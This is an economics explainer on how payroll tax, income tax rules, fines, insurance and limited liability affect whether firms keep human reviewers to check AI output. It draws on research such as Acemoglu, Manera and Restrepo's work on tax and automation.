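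But the firms with the higher rate also invested less, rather than buying more machines to replace the people. Benzarti and Harju think this is most likely because the tax left firms short of cash, though workers and equipment may also have been complements. The study is evidence that payroll tax reduces routine employment, but not that it does so through automation. An AI subscription would differ from the machinery of the 2000s because a firm can start one with little money up front.

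A comparison between firms may also understate how much a nationwide payroll tax lowers wages. A Finnish firm whose payroll tax rate was 2 points higher than its neighbour's could not easily cut wages, because its staff could work for the neighbour instead. When every employer in a country pays the same tax, workers have no lower-taxed firm to move to, so wages may fall more. Industry-wide pay agreements, which covered over 90 percent of Finnish employees, may also have kept wages from adjusting.

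The UK's 2025 tax rise did apply nationally. From April of that year, the government raised the employer rate by 1.2 percentage points to 15 percent and lowered the annual earnings at which the tax starts from £9,100 to £5,000. The Institute for Employment Studies' *The unintended consequences of good intentions* puts the cost at about £900 a year for an employee on the median wage. Cominetti and Thwaites noted in *Minimum wage, maximum pressure?* (2025) that the lower threshold raised costs fastest for low-paid jobs. Before any allowance for small employers, the two changes add 2.2 percent to the cost of a reviewer on £40,000 and 3.5 percent to the cost of one on £20,000.

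UK firms expected their workers to bear only part of the rise in National Insurance contributions (NICs), the UK's payroll tax. When Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues surveyed businesses for *The expected impact of changes in NICs on UK firms* (2025), the firms planned to spread the cost over lower profit margins, higher prices, lower wages and fewer staff. Oxford Economics, in *What the rise in NICs means for the UK labour market* (2025), forecast 55,000 fewer jobs and pay growth 0.2 percentage points lower.

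The rise's actual effects are hard to separate from those of the minimum wage increase in the same week, because there was no untaxed group of employers to compare with. A month after the rise, Oxford Economics' *Employment nowcast suggests limited impact from NICs rise* (2025) reported no sign of large-scale job losses and found that firms were prioritising keeping staff over hiring. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury had modelled the effect on hiring, retention and pay in smaller firms. The minister's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Employers' Contributions* (2026), referred to the impact note published with the original bill.

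*Should we pay employers to take people on?* (Evans 2026) reports that the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility assumes a 1 percent rise in labour costs reduces employers' demand for labour by 0.4 percent. At that rate, a 7.65 percent tax borne entirely by employers would reduce demand by about 3 percent. The 0.4 percent figure is an average over all kinds of work, and demand for reviewers may respond more strongly because firms can replace a reviewer with a ten-cent AI check much more easily than they can replace a plumber.

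### If every tax on the reviewer's pay disappeared

The employer's payroll tax is only part of the labour tax wedge, which also includes the worker's contributions and income tax. Removing the whole wedge gives an upper bound on how much taxes on pay could affect human review.

The US tax wedge is an estimated 25.5 percent of labour cost, a figure examined later in the comparison of taxes on labour and capital. If the government abolished the whole wedge and the reviewer's take-home pay stayed the same, a review would cost the employer $3.23 × (1 − 0.255), or $2.41. It would then break even at an error rate of $2.41 ÷ $240, or about 1.0 percent. If AI errors halve every year, the error rate would take log₂(1 ÷ 0.745), or 0.42 years, to fall from 1.35 percent to that level, so the firm would keep the reviewer for about five months longer.

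The OECD puts the tax wedge for a single American on the average wage at 30.0 percent, and removing it would delay the end of human review by about six months. Removing Belgium's wedge, the largest in the OECD at 52.5 percent, would delay it by almost 13 months.

These are upper bounds because workers would almost certainly get some of the gain. It is also unclear whether taxes on workers raise what employers pay. Sumiya and Bagger (2025), in *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses*, studied a Danish reform that changed husbands' tax rates depending on what their wives earned. Low-income husbands' hourly wages before tax fell by about 4 percent when the share they kept of each extra krone fell by 10 percent. For men on medium incomes, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

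The Danish wages changed through promotions and moves between jobs. Higher taxes may have made it less worthwhile to seek a better job, so employers were not necessarily getting the same work for less money. The finding is still evidence against the assumption behind the five-month figure, that a firm has to pay a reviewer more to make up for income tax.

### Training the reviewer

A firm may also have to train people to catch an AI system's mistakes. In *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin, 2025), Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that US tax law makes such training harder than buying the AI. She contrasts the immediate write-off for equipment with six restrictions on training.

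Two of the restrictions concern the purpose of the training. Under section 162 of the tax code, education qualifies as a business expense if the employer requires it or if it improves skills the person needs in their present work, but not if it provides the minimum education for the job or prepares someone for a new trade. Three more restrictions come from section 127, which lets an employer give each worker up to $5,250 of tax-free education a year. Many courses cost more than that limit. Large shareholders can receive no more than 5 percent of the benefits, which excludes most owner-run firms, and the programme must not mainly benefit highly paid staff. Finally, she complains that training has no equivalent of the full first-year deduction for machines.

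*Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Sharfuddin, 2025), a comment to the White House science office, asks for deductions to cover training needed to "use or supervise AI systems". Sharfuddin worries that moving a clerk from entering invoices to supervising the software that enters them could count as preparing the clerk for a new trade.

The argument is weaker for reviewers than it first appears. Sharfuddin accepts that ordinary pay is deductible, so a firm can deduct the wages it pays people while they train. Teaching an existing reviewer to find errors also improves skills for their present job, as section 162 requires. The tests she quotes come from an IRS guide written largely for the person taking the course. When an employer pays for a course that doesn't meet those tests, it can generally still deduct the cost as wages. But the worker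 then owes income tax on the value of the course, and both worker and employer owe payroll tax on it.

For a $2,000 course, the employer's payroll tax would be $153, or half a cent per review over a full-time year. If the firm also raised the reviewer's pay to cover the reviewer's own taxes on the course, assuming a 22 percent income tax rate, the total would be about $1,060, or 3.4 cents per review. That cost matters to a small firm, but it is much less than the 23 cents that payroll tax adds to the cost of the review itself. A firm with a qualifying section 127 programme would avoid it.

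Firms respond to tax breaks for training, though partly by changing who gets trained and when. Sharfuddin cites a 2004 study by Leuven and Oosterbeek of an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 and over. Training rates rose by about 15 to 20 percent at age 40, largely because firms shifted training towards workers who qualified.

### Contractors and reviewers abroad

A firm that hires a self-employed reviewer pays no employer payroll tax. The contractor pays both the employer's and the employee's shares, which the Social Security Administration lists as 12.4 percent for Social Security and 2.9 percent for Medicare, or 15.3 percent in all. US law applies these rates to 92.35 percent of the contractor's profit.

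An employee paid $45.00 an hour costs the firm $48.44 and keeps $41.56 after payroll taxes. A contractor would have to charge about $48.40 to keep the same amount. At that rate, the firm would save only four cents an hour, so nearly all of the apparent tax saving would disappear. Firms may still find contractors cheaper because they receive no health insurance or paid leave, or because they accept lower take-home pay.

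A firm cannot turn an employee into a contractor just by changing the contract, because the legal test in the United States depends largely on how much control the firm has over the way the person works. A firm that wants careful checking has reason to set the reviewer's procedure, hours and minimum time per case, and each of these makes the reviewer look more like an employee. Using contractors for small amounts of work does involve less paperwork from 2026, when the threshold for reporting payments to a contractor to the IRS rises from $600 to $2,000 a year. The contractor owes tax on the money either way.

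Hiring reviewers in another country can save far more, but mostly because of lower wages. Suppose a reviewer employed in Costa Rica earns $15 an hour. Employer contributions there are 19.8 percent of labour cost, which adds about 25 percent to the wage. A four-minute review then costs $1.25, including 25 cents of tax, slightly more than the 23 cents of US payroll tax that the firm avoids.

If the reviewer abroad caught as many errors as the American one, the review would break even at an AI error rate of 0.52 percent instead of 1.35 percent. With errors halving every year, human checking would stay worthwhile for about 16 months longer, compared with the 39 days lost to the US employer's payroll tax. A lower catch rate would reduce this gain, and if the reviewer abroad caught only 23 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, they would be no better value than the American one.

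## How does income tax treat wages, AI spending and the losses from AI errors?

Income tax treats a reviewer's wages and an AI subscription the same way. A US firm that spends $7,000 on either deducts the full $7,000 that year and, at the 21 percent federal corporate rate, owes $1,470 less tax. The same goes for fees charged per document or per use. A firm that buys AI only in these ways has nothing to depreciate, so it benefits from tax breaks for equipment only if its supplier passes them on in lower prices.

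Depreciation matters to firms that own servers, build software or buy long-lived software outright. A firm that prepays a three-year subscription generally has to spread the deduction over the three years.

### When firms can deduct hardware and software

Congress made the immediate write-off for servers permanent in the 2025 tax act, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Under the earlier law, according to the IRS notice, the first-year deduction had been shrinking by 20 percentage points a year since the start of 2023 and would have ended for most property in 2027. The earlier law still applies to servers bought under older contracts. For example, a firm that signed a binding contract in December 2024 and installed the servers in 2025 can deduct 40 percent of their cost in the first year and the rest on the ordinary schedule. A firm can also decline the immediate write-off for a whole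 class of property.

The building that houses the servers gets much less generous tax treatment than the servers themselves. Firms normally deduct the cost of a business building evenly over 39 years (Brosy 2025, *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*). The 2025 act lets them write off some new buildings at once, but only those used for manufacturing, farm and chemical production, and some refining. Data centres do not appear to qualify.

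When a firm can deduct the cost of developing its own software depends on where the work is done. The law counts all software development as research, according to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), and since 2025 firms have been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately. From 2022 to 2024 they had to spread those costs over five years. They must still spread the cost of development abroad over 15 years, even if they abandon the software sooner. Firms can generally deduct the full cost of ready-made software immediately, as they can with servers.

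### What an earlier deduction is worth

To measure what a firm gains by getting its tax saving sooner, discount each year's deduction to its value today:

z = D₀ + D₁ ÷ (1 + r) + D₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here D₀ is the share of the price that the firm deducts in the year of purchase, D₁ the share a year later, and so on, and r is the discount rate. An immediate write-off makes z equal to 1. Compared with a slower schedule, it is worth

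tax rate × (1 − z) × price

The ordinary schedule for servers is five years. The method in Tax Notes' *Sec. 168 Accelerated cost recovery system*, applied to a five-year asset, has the firm deduct 40 percent of the remaining cost each year, then switch to equal amounts once that gives a larger deduction. The firm normally counts only half a year at the start, so the deductions run over six tax years. For a $10,000 server and a 7 percent discount rate, they are:

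| Years after purchase | Deduction | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $3,200 | $2,991 |
| 2 | $1,920 | $1,677 |
| 3 | $1,152 | $940 |
| 4 | $1,152 | $879 |
| 5 | $576 | $411 |
| Total | $10,000 | $8,898 |

The delay reduces the value of the deductions by $1,102, so at a 21 percent tax rate an immediate write-off is worth about $230, or 2.3 percent of the price. The gain is only 1.4 percent of the price compared with the old law's 40 percent first-year deduction for 2025.

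The write-off is worth more at higher discount rates, but no plausible rate makes the gain very large. It is worth 1.1 percent of the price at a discount rate of 3 percent and 3.1 percent at a rate of 10 percent. Even a firm so short of cash that it discounts the future at 15 percent a year gains only 4.3 percent. The gain is small because five years is already a fairly short wait.

The same formula gives the cost of waiting for other kinds of spending, again at a 7 percent discount rate.

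| Spending | When the firm deducts it | Cost of waiting, as a share of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' wages, AI subscriptions and usage fees | At once | None |
| Servers and US software development under current law | At once | None |
| Servers on the ordinary schedule | Over five years | 2.3% |
| US software development, 2022 to 2024 | Over five years | 3.2% |
| Software development abroad | Over 15 years | 7.8% |
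| An ordinary business building | Over 39 years | About 13% |

The rule on foreign development could apply to some reviewers' pay. The firm deducts the $1.25 review in Costa Rica from the earlier example at once, as an ordinary running cost. But a reviewer's corrections can also serve as training data for the AI. If the IRS treated some of that reviewer's pay as foreign software development, the firm would have to spread the deduction for that part over 15 years, which would cost it about 10 cents per review.

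Current income tax law treats a server and a reviewer's wage alike because the firm deducts both immediately. The ordinary depreciation schedule, which spreads the server's deduction over several years, slightly favours the wage. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) argues that generally available rules, such as sales tax exemptions for business purchases, make the tax system more neutral and are not subsidies. For income tax alone, that fairly describes the write-off when a firm buys servers with its shareholders' money. Michel's argument leaves out payroll tax, which the firm pays on the reviewer but not on the server, and it doesn't hold when the firm borrows.

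The UK also lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once. At the UK's main corporate tax rate of 25 percent, doing so instead of following the US five-year schedule would be worth 2.8 percent of the equipment's price. Since May 2025, New Zealand has let firms deduct 20 percent of a new asset's cost at once and the rest on the ordinary schedule.

### How much could reach a customer's AI bill

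Most of the servers that run AI belong to AI developers and cloud computing companies, which receive the tax saving first. They could pass on at most a little more than 2.3 percent of the server's price, because they pay tax on what they charge. A server's owner has to charge customers about $290 more to keep $230 after tax.

The user cost of capital, a standard formula for what a firm must earn to justify owning an asset, gives the same answer. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) sets it out in full. Without tax credits, it shows that income tax multiplies the revenue an asset must earn by

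(1 − tax rate × z) ÷ (1 − tax rate)

On the ordinary schedule, z is 0.89 and the result is 1.029, so a $10,000 server has to bring in revenue worth about $10,290 today. With an immediate write-off, z and the result are both 1, so the server has to bring in only $10,000. The owner could therefore charge 2.8 percent less for the hardware and be no worse off.

An AI bill covers electricity, buildings, research, staff and profit as well as hardware. If hardware accounts for half of the bill, an illustrative share, passing the full saving on to customers would lower the bill by 1.4 percent. That would cut the ten-cent AI check in the earlier example by about a seventh of a cent, while US payroll tax adds 23 cents to the competing human review. On an AI system that costs $1.00 per invoice, the firm would save 1.4 cents, whether or not a person checked the output.

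Customers may get less than this. If AI companies compete hard and can easily add servers, most of the saving should go into lower prices. If chips are scarce, the write-off mainly leads buyers to bid more for the same chips, and chipmakers keep part of the gain. AI companies with few rivals can keep some of the saving as profit.

The saving certainly reaches the companies that build data centres. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, reports that US corporate tax payments are falling steeply even as profits soar, and cites AI spending as a big reason. Some of this lost revenue will come back, because a firm that deducts a server's full price today has nothing left to deduct for it later. Brosy's figures put the cost to the government of the permanent write-off on all equipment at about $36 billion a year for the first ten years ($363 billion in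 total) and about $20 billion a year for the next 15 ($302 billion in total). Only a small part of this concerns AI. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that denying the write-off to businesses that control AI data centres, one of several proposals now before Congress, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

### How borrowing turns the tax into a subsidy

A firm that borrows to buy a server can deduct both the server's price and the interest on the loan. If the firm can deduct the full price immediately, that deduction already cancels the tax on the server's return, so the interest deduction is a subsidy.

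For example, a machine that costs $10,000, lasts one year and brings in $10,700 at the end of it returns 7 percent before tax. Deducting the full cost immediately saves the firm $2,100 in tax, so the machine costs it only $7,900. At the end of the year the firm pays 21 percent tax on the $10,700 and keeps $8,453. That is a 7 percent return on $7,900, the same as it would earn without the tax.

Now suppose the firm borrows the $7,900 at 7 percent interest. It repays $8,453, including $553 of interest, which uses up everything the machine earned after tax. But deducting the interest saves the firm $116 in tax, so it makes money on a machine that earned no more than the cost of the loan. It would break even if the machine returned only 5.5 percent.

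The effective tax rate on an investment is the gap between its return before tax and the return that savers receive, divided by the return before tax. Here the machine returns 5.5 percent and the lender receives 7 percent, so the rate is about minus 27 percent. If the lender paid 21 percent tax on the interest, the government would get its $116 back and the subsidy would disappear. The Congressional Research Service notes that lenders pay tax on only a limited amount of interest. Its own estimates include taxes on lenders and shareholders:

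| Corporate investment | Paid for with shareholders' money | Paid for with debt | Average mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 9.3% | −21.2% | 3.3% |
| Software | 7.8% | −23.3% | 1.8% |
| Research | −30.3% | −146.4% | −47.2% |

*The tax code already has an AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that the tax system subsidises borrowing for AI data centres and so adds to financial risk.

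Brosy and Elena Patel put the effective tax rate on computer equipment at minus 46 percent, according to Pomerleau's *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (2026). The rate is a share of the equipment's return, so it does not mean that the government pays 46 percent of a server's price. If savers want 5 percent after tax, the server only has to return 3.4 percent before tax at this rate.

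Most of a server's annual cost is its loss of value. If it loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the owner needs $33.40 for each $100 invested, compared with $35.00 without taxes. The subsidy therefore lowers the cost of the hardware by about 4.5 percent. If hardware makes up half of an AI bill, the bill falls by a little over 2 percent, which is less than a quarter of a cent on the ten-cent AI check.

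US law also limits how much interest a firm can deduct, and the 2025 act loosened the limit. As Brosy explains, firms can now deduct net interest of up to 30 percent of their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which is similar to the limit in most OECD countries. Since 2022 the limit had been 30 percent of earnings after depreciation. For a firm with $100 million of earnings before depreciation and $60 million of depreciation, the ceiling rises from $12 million to $30 million. A large write-off for servers therefore no longer reduces the interest a firm can deduct that year, so the firm can more often use both deductions in full.

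### The research credit

Unlike a deduction, a tax credit lowers the tax itself, so $1 of credit saves $1. The US research credit applies to spending on experiments, but there is dispute over how far it covers AI hardware.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used the credit to cut its federal income tax by $6.6 billion from 2023 to 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* that seven senators wrote to the company in October 2026 about its claim that AI data centres are experimental "pilot models". Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. The senators asked how much of the credit came from chips and other data centre equipment. That part is at most $6.6 billion. ITEP, a research group that campaigns for higher corporate taxes, argues in *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* that Congress did not intend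 the credit to pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs to run its business.

The answer matters more for the price of AI than the timing of deductions does. If a $10,000 server earned an illustrative 10 percent credit, its owner would save $1,000 in tax. The owner would also have to reduce its deduction by $1,000, which would add $210 to its tax. The remaining $790 is more than three times what the immediate write-off is worth. If the owner passed on the full saving, the hardware would be 10 percent cheaper and the ten-cent AI check would cost half a cent less.

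Treasury regulations exclude ordinary quality-control inspection from research costs, so a firm may earn the research credit for experimental work on an AI checker but not for paying a person to check invoices. The credit favours AI more clearly than the write-off does, though it covers only the cost of developing the checker, not of running it.

The Meta case also shows that a company's overall tax rate is a poor guide to its incentives. Gioino reports that Meta's rate was 2 percent for the first nine months of 2026. Most of the gap from the 21 percent statutory rate came from a single $8 billion benefit, without which Meta's rate would have been about 17 percent. The benefit followed a change in how the Treasury applies a minimum tax to past research spending, so Meta could not get it again by buying more servers.

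### Firms without profits

A tax deduction helps a firm only when it has income to deduct it from. A US corporation that makes a loss carries it forward and deducts it from future profits, rather than receiving a payment from the government.

This can leave an immediate write-off worth no more than the ordinary schedule. Take a start-up that buys the $10,000 server and makes its first taxable profit five years later. It could write off the server at once and carry a $10,000 loss forward, or use the ordinary schedule and let the yearly deductions accumulate as losses. Either way, it saves $2,100 in tax in year five. If its first profit came after two years, the immediate write-off would be worth about $60 more than the ordinary schedule, compared with $230 more for a firm that is already profitable.

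A loss-making firm may even decline the immediate write-off and choose the slower schedule, partly because losses carried forward can offset only 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. Depreciation deducted in that later year has no such limit.

A start-up with no profits has to wait for the tax saving on both its reviewers' wages and its AI subscriptions, so the delay doesn't change how the two compare. But the start-up has a reason to rent computing power rather than buy hardware, because a profitable owner can deduct the hardware's cost at once and might share the benefit through lower prices.

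### Damages and other losses from errors

Income tax reduces both sides of the decision rule, the cost of a review and the loss it prevents. When an AI system pays an invoice twice and the firm cannot recover the money, the firm's taxable income falls. Compensation to a customer or supplier is also generally deductible if the claim arose from the firm's business, and this usually includes punitive damages paid to a private person. With a tax rate of τ, the firm keeps the review if

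(1 − τ) × p × d × L > (1 − τ) × cost of the review

The two (1 − τ) terms cancel. In the worked example, with a 2 percent error rate, a review costs $3.23 including payroll tax and prevents an average loss of $4.80. After income tax at 21 percent, the review costs $2.55 and prevents a loss of $3.79. The break-even error rate is still 1.35 percent, and it would be the same with a corporate tax rate of 35 percent or zero.

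This works only if the firm gets both deductions at about the same time. If a loss exceeds the firm's profits, the firm has to wait to deduct the rest. After a five-year wait, each dollar of that loss saves 15 cents of tax in today's money, while each dollar of wages saved 21 cents when the firm was profitable. The delayed loss therefore costs the firm 1.08 times as much after tax as the same amount of wages, which roughly cancels the effect of the employer's payroll tax. Income tax thus slightly favours review where an error could wipe out a year's profits.

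### Fines

US firms generally cannot deduct fines or other payments to a government for breaking the law. A firm therefore bears the full cost of a fine but, after the deduction, only 79 percent of the cost of a reviewer. Each dollar of fines costs the firm as much as $1.27 of deductible spending (1 ÷ 0.79).

If the whole $400 loss in the example were a fine, the review would be worth $6.08 instead of $4.80 and would break even at an AI error rate of 1.06 percent instead of 1.35 percent. With AI errors halving every year, the firm would keep the reviewer about 124 days longer, more than three times the 39 days lost to the employer's payroll tax.

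Fines offset payroll tax if they make up 29 percent of the average loss from an error. At that share, their higher after-tax cost adds as much to the loss as payroll tax adds to the cost of the review, which is 7.65 percent. Few mistakes on invoices lead to a fine, but an AI error in lending, hiring or healthcare may break the law, and fines could be a larger part of the loss.

The rule has exceptions. A firm can deduct money it pays to compensate victims, repair damage or comply with the law, if the court order or settlement identifies the payment as such. If $300 of a $400 settlement with a regulator goes to the affected customers and $100 goes to the government, the settlement costs the firm as much after tax as $427 of deductible spending. The equivalent would be $506 if none of the settlement were deductible. A fine costs more after tax than a wage of the same size only if the firm pays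 tax, so the two cost the same for a start-up that never makes a profit.

### Insurance and limited liability

A firm can insure against some AI errors and deduct the premiums as an ordinary business cost, but it can't deduct a loss that the insurer pays for. If it carries the risk itself, it deducts the losses when it pays them. Either way, the deduction comes at about the same time as the payment, so income tax gives the firm little reason to prefer insurance to carrying the risk itself.

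Insurance has a larger effect on how much of the loss the firm considers. Suppose an error costs $20,000 and an insured firm pays the first $5,000. Without insurance, the $3.23 review is worthwhile until the AI makes fewer than one error in about 3,700 cases, but the insured firm would stop reviewing at one in about 930. If errors halve every year, the insured firm would drop the reviewer two years sooner.

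An insurer can prevent this by requiring human review as a condition of cover or by charging less to firms that do it. Keeping the reviewer then lowers the firm's premiums, and because premiums and wages are both deductible, the tax rate again doesn't affect the choice. But a policy that only requires a person to approve each output would also reward firms whose reviewers approve everything without reading it. Insurance is less likely to weaken the effect of fines, because many policies exclude them and some places forbid insuring against them.

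Contracts can also shift losses. If an AI supplier limits its liability for mistakes, the firm using the system bears more of the loss and has more reason to check the system's work. The firm has less reason to check if its own terms limit what customers can claim.

When a company owes more in damages than it can pay, the law also normally limits its shareholders' loss to their investment, and the victims go without the rest. Suppose an AI error could cause $16 million of harm, and the liable company has $2 million and no insurance. If the whole harm is counted, a $3.23 review that catches 60 percent of such errors is worth its cost until they occur in fewer than about one in 3 million cases. The company can lose only $2 million, so it stops reviewing at about one in 370,000. If the error rate halves every year, the company drops the reviewer three years before the review stops being worthwhile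 for everyone affected.

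## Does the tax system as a whole favour automation?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that US taxes cause too much automation. The taxes that a firm counts seem too small to tilt a whole economy towards machines. Payroll tax adds 7.65 percent to the cost of most reviewers, and the firm's income tax is nearly the same whether it pays for a reviewer or a server. But they also count taxes that the firm doesn't, such as the worker's income tax, and ask what is best for society rather than for the firm.

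### Automating marginal tasks

In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and a firm can give each task to workers or to machines. The authors rank the tasks by how good workers are at them compared with machines. Firms give machines the tasks at the bottom of the ranking and people the tasks at the top. In between is a threshold task that costs the same either way:

wage ÷ worker's output = cost of the machine ÷ machine's output

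Automation moves the threshold up the ranking. Automating a task close to the threshold, which is called so-so automation, saves the firm almost nothing but still takes work away from somebody.

Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $99 with a machine, so automating it saves the firm $1. At the authors' labour tax rate of 25.5 percent, the worker kept only $74.50 of the $100. Part of that was a premium over what the worker's time was worth elsewhere. The authors set the premium at 15 percent, the middle of the 5 to 25 percent long-run fall in earnings that most studies find after people lose a job. The worker's time was therefore worth about $63. If the worker finds no other job, society has spent $99 on a machine to free up $63 worth of time. (Some of the $99 is tax too, so the true loss is a little less than $36.)

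There is no such loss if the worker moves straight to an equally good job. In the model, though, automating more tasks can reduce demand for labour, which lowers wages and leads some people to work less.

Cheaper machines can also help workers. If a firm upgrades the machines that already do a task, nobody loses work, and the tasks that people still do become more valuable. The paper therefore distinguishes a tax on all capital from an automation tax, which applies only to machines doing tasks that people could do at a similar cost.

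### How the authors measure the taxes

Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5 percent of what a worker costs. They combine the 15.3 percent payroll tax, counting both the employer's and the worker's share, with an average income tax of about 10 percent. They add about 3 points because workers seem to value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at only 65 cents. The total is lower than the sum of these figures because benefits are not taxed. People who take a job may also lose welfare or disability payments, and counting that loss as a tax adds 8 points, raising the rate to 33.5 percent.

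They calculate separate effective tax rates on capital by type of business (ordinary corporations and businesses whose owners pay the tax directly) and by source of funding (debt and the owners' money), then average them. For corporations, they use the share of profits actually paid in tax, 17.5 percent in 2018, rather than the statutory 21 percent. The resulting rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax act. More generous write-offs account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

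Eric Zwick, commenting on the paper when it was published, objected that faster write-offs change only when deductions are taken, so tax revenue in years with generous write-offs makes the long-run rate look too low. He added that the change in timing is worth little when interest rates are low. The paper does discount future deductions when valuing the write-offs, but its corporate tax rate comes from yearly revenue, where Zwick's concern applies. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), goes further and says that timing largely explains the low figure.

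### Effective rates after the 2025 tax act

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) offers a check on this criticism, because it uses the statutory tax rate and discounts each deduction to its present value. Its rates for corporations are even lower than 5 percent:

| Corporate investment | Effective rate under the old 2025 rules | Effective rate after the 2025 act | Change in the yearly cost of using the asset |
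|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −2.5% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Staff training | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Today's low tax rates on capital therefore cannot be dismissed as an effect of timing. Without the act, they would have been much higher because the immediate write-off was due to expire. The US Treasury (2024), using its own method, had estimated the rate on corporate equipment at 15 percent in 2025 and 22 percent from 2027.

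The last column of the table supports Zwick's other point, that the effect on firms is small. The effective rate on ready-made software fell by more than 18 percentage points, but using it became only 1.7 percent cheaper, because most of its yearly cost, like that of servers, is loss of value rather than the return to investors. The Congressional Research Service expects the act's write-off rules to raise business investment by about 1.3 percent.

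Staff training, which firms could already deduct immediately, now faces the same effective tax rate as software. The rate for training excludes the payroll and income taxes the worker may owe on a course.

### The taxes that the model recommends

How heavily a government should tax labour or capital depends on how much the supply shrinks in response. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when the share that suppliers keep after tax rises by 1 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues use 0.70 for labour and 0.65 for capital. With these values and the 15 percent premium for having a job, their formulas are:

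capital tax ÷ (1 − capital tax) = g ÷ 0.65

labour tax ÷ (1 − labour tax) = g ÷ 0.70 − 0.15 × (1 − g)

Here g rises with the government's need for revenue. Raising as much revenue as the US system did in the 2010s requires a g of about 0.236, which gives a tax of 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labour. The last term lowers the labour tax because too few people would have jobs even without taxes. If that term were zero, both rates would be roughly 21 percent.

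The paper also covers the case of a government that cannot make the whole change. An automation tax of 10.15 percent would then lead a firm to automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent.

| Policy | Capital tax | Labour tax | Automation tax | Employment | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system of the 2010s | 10.00% | 25.50% | None | – | – |
| Optimal taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | None | +4.02% | +0.44% |
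| Automation tax only | 10.00% | 25.50% | 10.15% | +1.14% | −0.10% |
| Automation tax and a new capital tax | 8.39% | 25.50% | 12.90% | +1.59% | +0.16% |
| Automation tax and a lower labour tax | 10.00% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.20% |

Under the optimal taxes, an automation tax is unnecessary because wages and machine prices reflect what labour and capital are worth to society. The range of tasks that firms automate shrinks by 4.1 percent. The benefit to people is equivalent to only 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because the extra work takes up time they valued.

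In the fourth row, the best policy is to cut the tax on capital while taxing automation. This encourages firms to use more machinery where machines are clearly better, but discourages them from replacing people where the saving is small.

The paper also estimates that cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1 percent, at a cost to the government of about $163,000 per job. Had the government used the same money to cut taxes on labour, each job would have cost about $46,000, and firms would have had less reason to automate rather than more.

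These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the conference draft, gives optimal rates of 9 percent on labour and 22 percent on capital, and an employment gain of 6.5 percent. The figures also come from simulations, and at the conference Olivier Blanchard said he was disappointed not to see more direct evidence, such as from countries or industries where different taxes might have led firms to choose different technologies.

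Moving to the optimal taxes would modestly help the reviewer in the worked example. If take-home pay stayed the same, cutting the labour tax from 25.5 to 18.22 percent would lower the cost of a review from $3.23 to $2.94. If AI errors halved every year, the firm would then keep the reviewer about 49 days longer. Raising the capital tax to 26.65 percent would make software roughly 4 percent more expensive to use, which would add less than half a cent to a ten-cent AI check.

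### How much capital responds to tax

Most of the published discussion concerned the elasticity of 0.65. Zwick thought it too low, and cited a study of early write-off incentives that put it between 6 and 14. Robert Hall cited Robert Barro's argument that supply is infinitely elastic, and suggested that the best capital tax would then be around 10 percent instead of 27. Lawrence Katz worried that capital can easily leave the country.

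The formulas show how high the elasticity would have to be for the actual taxes to be optimal. With labour taxed at 25.5 percent, a 10 percent capital tax is optimal if the elasticity is about 2.8, and a 5 percent tax if it is about 6. If the elasticity were infinite, the optimal capital tax in the model would be zero.

Acemoglu replied that capital may respond strongly to one firm's demand while total saving responds much less. He thought the best studies put the elasticity at around 0.7, but agreed that the evidence is noisy. Hall also argued that wealthy people supply most capital, so the behaviour of typical savers is irrelevant. However, one of the studies that Acemoglu and his coauthors rely on, about Danish wealth taxes, does cover the wealthy. It implies a long-run elasticity of 0.58 for wealthy households and 1.15 for very wealthy ones, or 1.9 if investments return 7 percent a year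 after tax. All of these are below 2.8. They also come from a small, open economy, so they probably already reflect some movement of capital abroad. On this evidence, the direction of the bias seems fairly certain, but its size is still uncertain.

Zwick also asked why the model assumes a flaw in the labour market but none in the capital market, where firms often struggle to borrow. Adding an equally large capital-market flaw to the model cut the gains from moving to optimal taxes by about half.

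### Income and consumption taxes as baselines

Hemel argued in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020) that whether a tax system favours capital depends on which system it is compared with. Suppose a worker earns $10 and invests it for a year at 10 percent. An income tax of 40 percent leaves the worker $6.36 to spend. A consumption tax of 40 percent leaves $6.60, because it doesn't reduce the rate of return. A tax of 40 percent on wages and 20 percent on investment income leaves $6.48. This third system favours capital compared with the income tax but penalises capital compared with the consumption tax.

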